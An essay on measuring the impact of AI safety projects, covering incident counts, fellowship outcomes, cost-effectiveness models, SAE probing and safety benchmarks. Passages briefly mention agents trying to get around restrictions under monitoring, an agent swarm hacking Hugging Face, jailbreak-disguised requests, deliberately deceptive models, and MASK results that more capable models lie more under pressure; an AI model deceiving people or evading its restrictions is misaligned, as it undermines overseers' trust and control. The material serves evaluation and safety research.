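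The first of these questions will be settled in 2030, and researchers can't check until then whether people change their minds as much as they predicted. Anyone can already answer some of the questions through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that includes the extinction question and four of the most informative early events.

A small team can't repeat the whole study, which took well over a year, but it can use the formula. For example, the team gave a probability of 0.012 that the evaluation tool will change a developer's decision. Knowing for certain whether a developer will use the tool would resolve 13% of the uncertainty about that outcome. Knowing whether the developer will run it before releases would resolve 17%, knowing whether they will learn something new would resolve 22%, and knowing whether they will change a decision when the earlier links hold would resolve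 30%. Dividing each percentage by the weeks its check takes puts the checks in the same order as before.

Three of these four scores are higher than any event's average in the study, where the highest average was about 15% among the experts and 6.3% among the superforecasters. This is partly because every step has to succeed for the tool to work. The team's scores also concern a much easier question. The team could resolve all of its uncertainty about the developer's decision and still not know how much that decision affected existential risk.

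### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one in which luck or a last safeguard prevents harm. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents belongs in any count of incidents, even though it didn't cause an existential catastrophe.

It is tempting to use the yearly number of incidents as a gauge of danger, but the number that people hear about depends on three things: how much people use AI, how often it fails, and how many of the failures somebody discloses. For example:

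| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 1 million | 4 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 50 | 37.5 |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 150 |
| Share disclosed | 20% | 40% |
| Incidents people hear about | 10 | 60 |

The public count rises sixfold, even though the number of incidents per hour of use has fallen by a quarter. The actual number of incidents has tripled, and if each had the same small chance of turning into a catastrophe, the total danger has tripled too. Someone who knew only that the public count had risen from 10 to 60 couldn't tell how much of the rise came from more use, more disclosure or worse behaviour.

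Disclosure is the hardest part to measure. The Baker Panel thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses, which left the company with an incomplete picture of its refineries. A developer that discourages reports will therefore seem to become safer. A project that helps people report AI incidents will probably raise the count if it succeeds, which will make developers seem more dangerous.

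Founders can make incident counts more useful by choosing one type of incident, keeping its definition fixed, and dividing by the amount of use where developers publish it. They can also look at how each incident was discovered. If monitors catch nine out of ten attempts by agents to get around their restrictions, and outsiders discover the tenth, a founder learns more about the safeguards from that split than from the total.

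Single incidents can be more informative than trends. If the records of an attack are available, the evaluation team can run its tool on the same model, or a similar one, and see whether the tool would have flagged the behaviour beforehand. The team should finalise the tool's settings before reading how the attack happened, because almost any tool can seem to predict an event its makers already know about. A success would support the claim that developers can learn something new from the tool, though only for one kind of danger, and a failure would count against it.

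### Do these projects have feedback loops?

In the forum discussion about charity evaluators, the pandemic researcher supported his claim that projects have earlier steps by listing questions his field can answer now. If a certain fraction of people have a virus, how much of it should appear in genetic sequencing data? Can the team identify unknown viruses? Which way of preparing samples gives the highest concentration of human viruses? He expected technical work on existential risk to succeed most where such feedback is reliable and closely connected to the risk.

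The other participant had further doubts about the later steps. Someone would have to estimate how likely a small improvement in detection is to catch a threat that others would have missed, and how likely a catastrophic pandemic is.

The participant guessed that people would disagree substantially about all of these. The feedback could help someone compare two projects with the same narrow aim, such as two ways of identifying known viruses, but it couldn't show whether that aim was worth pursuing. The work could still be worth doing, but precise estimates of its value were unlikely to help much.

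The remaining disagreement was about how much a good result on an early step should raise confidence in the later ones, and the answer differs between fields. For pandemics, researchers can at least estimate from past outbreaks how much difference an earlier warning would have made. The participant also suggested that the problem in biosecurity is unusually clear compared with the one in AI alignment.

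Some comparisons are therefore much more reliable than others. If one version of the tool finds eight problems unknown to developers and another finds only two of those eight, the evaluation team has good reason to keep the first. It has no similar reason to think that finding eight new problems is worth more than gaining ten new safety researchers, because that comparison depends on every step between the feedback and the catastrophe.

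Brinkman and plex accept that nobody can yet predict with certainty what will make AI safer, and argue that this uncertainty makes careful thinking about impact more important. They said a later post would help readers measure their own impact, but it doesn't seem to have appeared by September 2026.

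## What should courses, fellowships and media projects track besides participants and views?

A course can lower existential risk only if its students learn something, take up work that uses it, and do work that nobody would have done otherwise. Each of these is harder to measure than attendance. Most training programmes track outcomes only up to the jobs their graduates take, and many video makers track only views.

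### From attendance to understanding

Lens Academy, a course provider that Luc Brinkman runs, argues that AI safety courses mostly measure exposure, such as whether a student has watched a video. In its own course, Lens Academy asks students to explain an idea in their own words and apply it in a new context. It also keeps a list of what students should learn, separate from the course material, so that experts can check whether the course teaches the right things. The approach is promising but nearly untested, since only 20 students took the seven-week trial version.

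A founder who copies the idea should test students before the course as well as after it. Suppose 80 people finish. At the end, 50 can explain why an AI system might resist correction, but 20 of them could already do so before the course. Three months later, 12 of the other 30 have forgotten. The course has given 18 people an understanding that lasted three months, far fewer than the 80 who finished. Whoever marks the answers shouldn't know which ones come from before the course. The questions should also change from year to year, or teachers will start to teach the test, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

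### Can MATS fellows explain the danger?

A test like this could have settled part of the argument over MATS in November 2025. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka claimed that half of the fellows couldn't explain the risk from AI, and that the median fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts. Ryan Kidd answered that the acceptance rate had fallen while mentor ratings, placements and coding scores had risen. Habryka replied that MATS was getting better at finding people with machine learning skill, which he didn't much care about, and that this was little evidence that they understood the risk.

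The acceptance rate is the weakest of Kidd's figures. It falls whenever more people apply for the same places, whether or not the new applicants are any good. It also depends on who counts as an applicant. Kidd gave a rate of 4.3% for summer 2025, but it is about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted.

Mentor ratings are more informative, because a mentor has watched the fellow work. Habryka found them the most interesting of the figures too, but he guessed that they had risen because MATS had added mentors who mainly want machine learning skill. Some invented numbers show how that could happen:

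| | Early cohort | Later cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fellows with strategy-minded mentors | 80% | 20% |
| Average rating from those mentors | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Share of fellows with engineering-minded mentors | 20% | 80% |
| Average rating from those mentors | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Overall average | 6.4 | 7.1 |

The overall average rises even though both groups of mentors have become less satisfied. MATS could check for this by looking only at mentors who have stayed for several years. Habryka asked whether MATS had ratings for each mentor over time, but Kidd had no plots ready.

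They partly agreed on what had changed. Kidd said that MATS had moved from theoretical towards experimental research, and that he would bet the average fellow now spends much more time on experiments than on reading about strategy. He thinks this is good. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows showed much interest. So the two men partly disagree about what makes a good fellow, and rating fellows can't resolve that disagreement.

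The claim that half of the fellows can't explain the danger is easier to check. Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts called it "sadly somewhat true", and had met people in the eighth who seemed never to have thought about existential risk. But this person also remembered that fellows who were strongly concerned about it were exceptions in both cohorts, which is some evidence against a steady decline. MATS could ask every fellow to write a one-page explanation of the danger at the start and end of the programme, and have outsiders mark the pages without knowing when each was written. Habryka and Kidd would still disagree about how much the result mattered, but they would no longer have to argue from the fellows they happened to meet.

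### What graduates go on to do

BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, reports that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind this figure. These details can change the result a lot. If a course has 400 graduates, 100 of them answer a survey and 25 of those have suitable jobs, the success rate is 25% among those who replied, but only about 6% of all graduates are confirmed successes. The true rate could be between 6% and 81%, depending on how many of the other 300 have suitable jobs.

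BlueDot is not unusual, since only two of the 17 programmes gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. None had stated its criteria for success before a cohort started. The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs training camps, to publish an assessment that it had shown only to funders. The assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who didn't answer, and a full cost per outcome.

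MATS publishes more than most, but its survey has similar problems. The 123 alumni who answered in 2025 came from all of the first eight cohorts, but mostly from the sixth to eighth. Those alumni had finished recently, and their first jobs may not show where their careers are heading. The share of earlier alumni who work in AI safety or security, 80%, is a better guide to that.

Counting jobs also treats all jobs alike. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, began by counting significant changes to people's career plans. It later weighted each change by its expected impact, so that a student who picks a different course no longer counts as much as an engineer who starts a research group. It then moved to a measure called discounted, impact-adjusted peak years, which also accounts for how long people stay and how soon they start. Each step requires more judgement, so two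 people who agree on how many readers changed their plans can still disagree tenfold about what the changes were worth.

A small programme can simply look up each graduate 18 months after they finish and write one line about what they work on. A job title at a frontier developer isn't enough, because the same title can cover research on controlling AI systems or on making them more powerful.

### Would they have done it anyway?

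Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the fullest public attempt to estimate how many participants' careers an AI safety programme changed. The camp puts newcomers into small project teams under a research mentor. Arb Research looked up 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 had published on AI after the camp but not before, not counting their camp projects. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety without the camp. That left 8 of the 101 people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

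Arb Research also surveyed past participants, and 24 answered, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't answer, the share for whom it was pivotal is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Arb Research estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

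The organisers proposed to spend between $60,000 and $300,000 a year on roughly 100 participants, so the cost per new researcher depends heavily on which numbers one picks:

| Share who become researchers because of the camp | At $60,000 a year | At $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $38,000 | $188,000 |

Arb Research's headline range is $12,000 to $30,000. The $30,000 assumes the larger budget and the higher success rate, so it is a middle estimate, not an upper limit. Arb Research put the average grant for a year of retraining in AI safety at $53,000, so even if every such grant produced a researcher who would otherwise have been lost, each would cost $53,000 on average. The camp looks cheaper in most of the table, but not in the bottom right corner.

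The weak point is how Arb Research judged what participants would have done without the camp. Excluding experienced people is sensible, but it doesn't replace a comparison with people who didn't attend. A beginner who applies to a safety camp is already interested and might have published two years later anyway. The filter may also have excluded someone with a background in AI who would never have switched to safety without the camp. Arb Research acknowledged the first problem, and its evaluator was still surprised by how many people seemed to owe their safety careers to the camp.

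The camp's organisers commissioned the study. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, disclosed that Arb's two directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are camp alumni. The study also uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Holton did the investigation independently, and the study includes the figure least favourable to the camp, 1.6%, so it doesn't seem promotional. But a donor would want someone with no ties to the camp to repeat the study.

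Kidd believes that the camp paid for an outside study because its fundraising was going badly, and that better-funded programmes had little reason to do the same. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Nobody else can learn from an unpublished evaluation or find its mistakes.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

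None of the 17 audited programmes has published a comparison with people who didn't take part. Most could make one, because they score applicants and reject the majority. The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above the admission cut-off with people just below it. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. Applicants who score 71 are probably no better than those who score 69, so if a much larger share of them work in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is a likely cause.

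The method depends on scores near the cut-off being noisy, and some evidence suggests that such judgements are noisy. A senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior safety researchers typically differed by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best was initially rated "below average".

Asking alumni directly is easier, but their answers are hard to interpret. In the older MATS survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two different answers, and fewer than half of the alumni replied. 30% also said they would have taken part without a stipend, which the auditor read as a sign that MATS selects people who would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone willing to work unpaid still needs a mentor and may not find one alone.

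Small cohorts make this comparison difficult. Suppose 60% of applicants who just missed out and 75% of those who just got in later work in AI safety. Detecting that difference with a simple comparison would take about 150 people in each group, by the formula behind the 141 million histories, and a full regression discontinuity would take more. If 30 of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort scored close to the admission cutoff, reaching 150 would take five cohorts. If the gap were 30 percentage points instead of 15, about 38 people per group would be enough. Most programmes are smaller than MATS, so they would have to pool their data.

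MATS also lets mentors choose their fellows, so admission has not depended on a single score. That may be changing, since MATS replaced separate reviews for each research stream with one central review for the summer 2026 cohort. The central review should at least make scores easier to compare across streams.

An organiser at ML4Good objected that the comparison covers the wrong people. The organiser said that in a group of 15, the top three often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that no one who narrowly missed admission is comparable to those three. The auditor, replying to a similar point from another commenter, argued that such applicants are also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Both could be right. The comparison is good evidence about whether to admit ten more people, but much weaker evidence about whether the programme should exist.

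Kidd raised a different objection, to a proposal for filling some places by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want the best fellows, and he thinks there are only a few years left to prepare for very capable AI. Those are reasonable grounds for not running a lottery, but not for declining to look up what past applicants did, which changes nothing for the current cohort. Kidd also said that the main goal of MATS is to get people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have got there eventually. The same comparison could test whether MATS speeds people up, by measuring how many months each group took to find a first job in the field.

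### Who else would have got the job?

Even a perfect comparison between accepted and rejected applicants can make a programme look effective when it has only changed who gets the jobs. Suppose 20 people who just got into a fellowship and 20 who just missed compete for ten AI safety jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get five. With it, employers trust the name on the CV and give all ten jobs to the fellows. Half of the fellows now work in AI safety and none of the others do, so the fellowship seems to have raised the chance of getting a safety job by 50 percentage points, even though it hasn't changed the number of people working in the field.

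Someone has to ask employers what difference each placement made. The auditor found that only 80,000 Hours had come close to doing this, when it reported 15 cases in which an organisation hired a person it hadn't otherwise been considering. A fellowship could ask the hiring manager for each placement what they would have done if the person hadn't applied. A fellowship makes much more difference by filling a post that would have stayed empty for another six months than by supplying a candidate slightly better than the runner-up, but both count as one placement.

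The answers probably depend on the kind of job. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed talent shortages in AI safety, thinks the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. She estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If she is right, a new junior researcher often takes a job that another would have taken, while someone able to supervise five juniors might make all of them useful.

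A placement can have some value even when the employer would have filled the post anyway. A fellowship that has tested its fellows saves employers the work of finding and assessing them, and hiring managers could estimate how many weeks this saves. A founder should report this as time saved rather than as new researchers.

### Coefficient Giving's evidence

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which pays for much of this training, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its main public evidence comes from surveys in 2020 and 2023. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who were doing, or seemed likely to do, promising work on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective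 altruism conferences. Only 2% named MATS, which was still new.

This is good evidence that many people now in the field credit such programmes with bringing them there. But the survey covered people who had ended up in the field, so it doesn't show how many others went to a university group and never did anything about existential risk. The 82 people who named a university group could be about a tenth of 800 members or a hundredth of 8,000. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through the programmes themselves, and people who know a funder is asking may think first of the projects it funds. The grantmaker who published the results mentioned both problems and warned that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022.

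The grantmaker also collected detailed stories, which are easier to check than the percentages. Marius Hobbhahn said that Apollo Research, the organisation he founded to test AI systems for deception, definitely wouldn't exist without MATS. He said the programme gave him time to develop the research plan and helped him find his first colleagues, and someone could check this with them. But he also credited personal grants, start-up funding and encouragement from people he met in the San Francisco Bay Area. If Apollo needed all of this support, a total that credited it to each source would count it several times.

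The stories are also cherry-picked, as the grantmaker acknowledged. A founder using this method should pick ten alumni at random and publish all ten stories, including those of people who went back to their old jobs.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety tried to measure programmes as different as a summer course and a conference in the same unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the model. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field, at peak productivity. The work must also be as relevant as research on adversarial robustness, which tries to stop people from fooling AI systems with specially designed inputs.

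The model adjusts everyone else up or down from that standard. For one participant over a 60-year period, the formula is:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work compared with an hour of a research scientist's. In the model, a professor counts as 10, a scientist as 1, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. A programme's benefit is the QARYs its participants produce with it, minus those they would have produced without it.

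The paper's simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work for 58 years, and the programme switches their research from a topic irrelevant to safety to adversarial robustness. Without a time discount, that gives 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars. The full model treats research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, which makes the 58 years worth only 2.9 years of work today and reduces the result to about 3 QARYs per million dollars.

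A companion model applied the same method to events for working researchers. Some of the main results were:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
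| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Funding one exceptional scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

In the model, a $5,200 party is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying an exceptional scientist to work on safety. This is because the party costs only about $15 per guest, many guests are professors, who count as ten scientists each, and the modellers assumed that attending shifts guests' later research very slightly towards safety. Nobody measured that shift, and if it were a tenth of the assumed size, the benefit would be a tenth as large too. The modellers called their assumptions first-pass guesses, most of them made after a short moment of thought. They also said that social events are harder to scale up than workshops.

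The time discount is a matter of substantive disagreement. At 20% a year, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a PhD. The modellers argue that new research fields grow quickly, so early work has more influence. Someone might instead think that the best safety research needs more advanced AI systems to study. If research gains 20% in value every year, one year of research today is worth only 0.23 years of research done eight years from now. The value of training students differs by a factor of about 26 between these two views. The choice of discount rarely changes the ranking of the student programmes. The main exception is the university group, which comes first if the discount is very high and joint last if it is very low.

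Estimates of quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) can easily go wrong. The AI Safety Camp study estimated that the camp produces about 333 QARYs per million dollars, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten good years of work. A reader pointed out that, with a 20% annual discount, even an endless career is worth only five years of research today, and that the model gives research engineers much less weight. The author then counted the ten years as about 4.5, lowered the estimate to about 75, and noted that a three-year delay before people start would halve it again.

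Even that estimate isn't comparable with the table, because it assumes a relevance of 1 for every year of the alumni's work. The model uses a relevance of 10 for research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in an AI system. If the alumni's work were equally relevant, the estimate would rise from 75 to 750. Whether the camp is better than funding an exceptional scientist directly therefore depends on a relevance figure that the Center for AI Safety assigned by judgement.

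There is little public sign that anyone still uses QARYs, and MATS and BlueDot report jobs instead. QARYs also don't count work by politicians, officials or campaigners. The breakdown is still useful, because a fellowship can estimate how many people it will affect, what they will work on and how long they will stay, then check each estimate later. A founder probably learns more from the three separate estimates than from multiplying them into one number.

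### What is a minute of video worth?

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried something similar for AI safety videos in 2025. Their measure is the number of quality-adjusted viewer-minutes that a channel produces for each dollar:

Score = viewer-minutes × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost in dollars

Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person in the world counts as 1, and someone with more influence, money or a more useful career counts for more. Qf is the fidelity of the message, or how much important content gets across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known explainer of AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear. Costs include the market value of unpaid work.

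For example, suppose people watch a channel for a million minutes and it cost $10,000 to make, which is 100 minutes per dollar. If Qa is 6, Qf is 0.5 and Qm is 0.8, the quality factor is 2.4 and the channel scores 240. Abramovitch and Chen put good AI safety channels at about 150 to 300. They calculated that a dollar would buy 10 minutes if it went to paying people the average world wage to watch videos, and about 8 minutes if it went to YouTube advertising, both before adjusting for quality.

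Abramovitch and Chen's first figures contained large errors, some of which the creators corrected in public. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI risk on TikTok, calculated that his score should be 389 instead of 18. He said that they had underestimated his viewing time by a factor of ten and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. Abramovitch rejected the lower cost and raised the original figure to $26,000, because Trazzi had worked for weeks without pay before asking for a grant. With that cost and the right viewing time, Trazzi's score was 160. He called the 389 quality-adjusted, but it seems to be a figure for plain viewer-minutes, because his 4.15 million minutes divided by $26,000 already gives 160.

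The quality factors could change the score just as much. Abramovitch and Chen gave Trazzi's TikTok clips an overall quality of 0.1. Trazzi arrived at 1.0, after halving his first figure for fidelity when another commenter objected. His 160 minutes per dollar therefore become 16 after adjusting for quality with their figure and remain 160 with his, even when everyone agrees on the minutes and the costs. Miles thought the analysis underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15 because it overstated his funding and left out his most popular videos. Chen replied that the cost was supposed to include the salary Miles had given up.

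Miles's audience got the highest quality factor, 12, partly because everyone mentioned him first when Abramovitch asked about 50 people for their favourite creators. Abramovitch chose only four of these people for their work in AI safety. He had met nearly all the others at two gathering places in San Francisco, and he acknowledged that this biased the answers. Like Coefficient Giving's survey, his survey started with people who were already interested and asked what they had watched.

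Minutes may not be the right unit either. One commenter argued that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters much less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the original costs, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while the next best channel had 36. Abramovitch answered that hardly anyone changes their life because of a one-minute clip. Neither had evidence about what viewers did afterwards.

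80,000 Hours said it also had no good data on who was watching its video about the scenario *AI 2027* or whether the video changed what they did. The video cost about $160,000 including staff time. By the end of 2025 it had 8.9 million views totaling 1.4 million hours, which works out to about 11 cents an hour. 80,000 Hours thinks an hour of watching could be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. It considers even the high end acceptable.

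### Views and emails

A media project can at least measure whether it changes people's minds. The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles and opinion pieces in newspapers, surveyed people before and after they read an article or watched a video. It found that an average of 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still did later. Its estimate that it has converted 1.8 million people is much less reliable, because it multiplies a survey result by newspaper circulation figures, and its founder said those figures may be too high. People who agree to read an article for a survey also pay more attention than people who skim a newspaper.

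Trazzi proposed counting the actions viewers take. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, he cites a May 2025 video from Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, on how to email a politician about AI risk in 17 seconds. The campaign group ControlAI had built a web tool for this. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

Another video, which ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations, had 1.4 million views. Trazzi believes it led to far fewer emails, based on conversations with people at both organisations. This is hearsay, and he gives no number. If he is right that the total was below 2,000, the rate was less than 0.15 emails per 100 views, and ranking the two videos by views would put them in the wrong order for emails generated.

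The comparison isn't entirely fair to the bigger video. Siliconversations spent its whole video urging people to send an email. Rational Animations may have given many more people their first explanation of the danger, and some of them might do something about it in two years. Trazzi says that judging every video by immediate actions would be short-sighted, because changing careers can take years. He suggests comparing videos that have the same purpose.

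His proposed formula replaces minutes with actions:

Score = views × Qa × Qf × Qm × successful actions per view

He then adds factors for how neglected a type of video is and how original its content is. Both are reasonable to care about, but the evaluator has to choose another number for each extra factor. If five subjective factors are each twice as high as they should be, the score is 32 times too high. The formula also counts an email and a new career as one action each, so it needs to either weight each kind of action differently or count each kind separately, and counting them separately is simpler.

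Email counts are also a proxy. If each person wrote to three politicians, 2,000 emails came from fewer than 700 people. Some of them might have written anyway, perhaps after seeing a later video. A politician's office may also file 50 near-identical messages as a single complaint. Siliconversations and ControlAI could learn more by giving each video its own link, asking senders whether they had contacted a politician about AI before, and calling a few of the offices a month later to ask whether anyone remembered the emails.

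## What should research, tool and policy projects track besides citations, downloads and meetings?

A citation shows that another researcher mentioned a paper, perhaps only to complete a list of related work. A download shows that somebody fetched a tool, and a meeting shows that a politician's office had time to meet. All of these measure adoption. Research, tool and policy projects can track better measures, though none of them shows whether a project reduced existential risk.

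### Does the method beat something simpler?

A research method can do everything its paper claims and still add nothing, because a developer could have got the same result with a simpler, cheaper method. Researchers call that simpler method a baseline. It shows roughly what would have happened without the new method, as rejected applicants do for a fellowship.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show how much this comparison can change a research team's plans. An AI model processes text as long lists of numbers that people can't read. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each entry, called a latent, stands for something a person would recognise. But nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, so it was unclear how well SAEs worked.

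In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful requests, a task that people care about for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The team argued that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible.

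The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number inside the model by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the request if the total is high enough. It learns the weights from labelled examples. The SAE probes worked the same way but used only one latent or a few. The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected the SAE probes to do better on this second set, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

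The opposite happened. The team scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of examples and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training examples. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

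The SAEs also seemed to lose useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations, the score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar examples, compared with about 0.001 on the training set.

SAEs did help the team clean its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team fixed the data before the final comparison. This fix also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

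The team then gave SAE research lower priority and turned to other topics, such as models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. It said its own result alone wouldn't have justified this, but other groups had reported similar disappointments. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple baselines could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns in data. Their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. Many of the earlier successes were detailed studies of a single example, and the paper notes that the rigour of their baselines varied.

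The result is strong evidence against using SAEs to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about their other uses. A test with labelled examples can't measure how well a method finds things nobody thought to label. The linear probe was also almost perfect, so SAEs could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues mention a study of biology-related misuse in which SAEs had a slight advantage, and they still expect SAEs to help with debugging mysterious failures.

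A research founder can track how much a method outperforms the best simple alternative on a task that somebody needs done. Citations can't replace this measurement, because papers that find the method useless also cite it. Someone other than the inventor should set up the baseline, since inventors tend to spend far more time improving their own method than the alternative.

### Would a more capable model have scored higher anyway?

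A safety method also has to beat ordinary progress in AI. Suppose a training method raises a model's honesty score from 60 to 66, but scores on that test rise by 6 points a year anyway as models become more capable. The method has brought the improvement forward by about a year. If scores stay flat or fall as models become more capable, the method may have produced an improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

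Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked which safety benchmarks have this problem. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. They chose the combination that varied most between models (the first principal component), which captured 71% of the variation. Then they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman correlation, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation, and −100% the reverse order.

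| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
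| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks are hard to tell apart from them. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability or computing power. They warned that this allows "safetywashing", in which people present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. The models studied are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

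The formula for a score can matter as much as the subject. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy on a knowledge test, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. For a model that always states the same confidence, the reason is easy to see:

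Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns 60% confidence to its answers is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but always assigns 80% confidence is badly calibrated, yet it gets a better score, 0.0225 + 0.0475 = 0.07, because it is right more often.

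A property can be important even if the correlation is high. A model with fewer misconceptions may well be safer, but developers will probably reduce misconceptions anyway by building more capable models. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow. They acknowledge that a team can instead keep the model fixed and measure only what its method adds, but say people drop such norms once a benchmark becomes popular. That is a good argument against a public leaderboard, but less of a concern for a founder's internal tests, because she decides what to compare.

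### Newer benchmarks

Some of the same researchers then built *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test meant to separate honesty from knowledge. They first give a model a task that rewards a false answer, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times without that pressure, to establish what it believes. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is true.

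Among 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest under pressure (−59.9%), so we shouldn't expect honesty on this test to improve by itself. However, the test doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect honesty score.

A negative correlation between safety scores and capability can also be misleading. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. The lower score then reflects the model's abilities rather than its behaviour.

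More recent work shows that the confusion between safety and capability persists. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and excluded eight benchmarks that didn't give usable rankings. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, and some agreed more closely with capability tests than with each other. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

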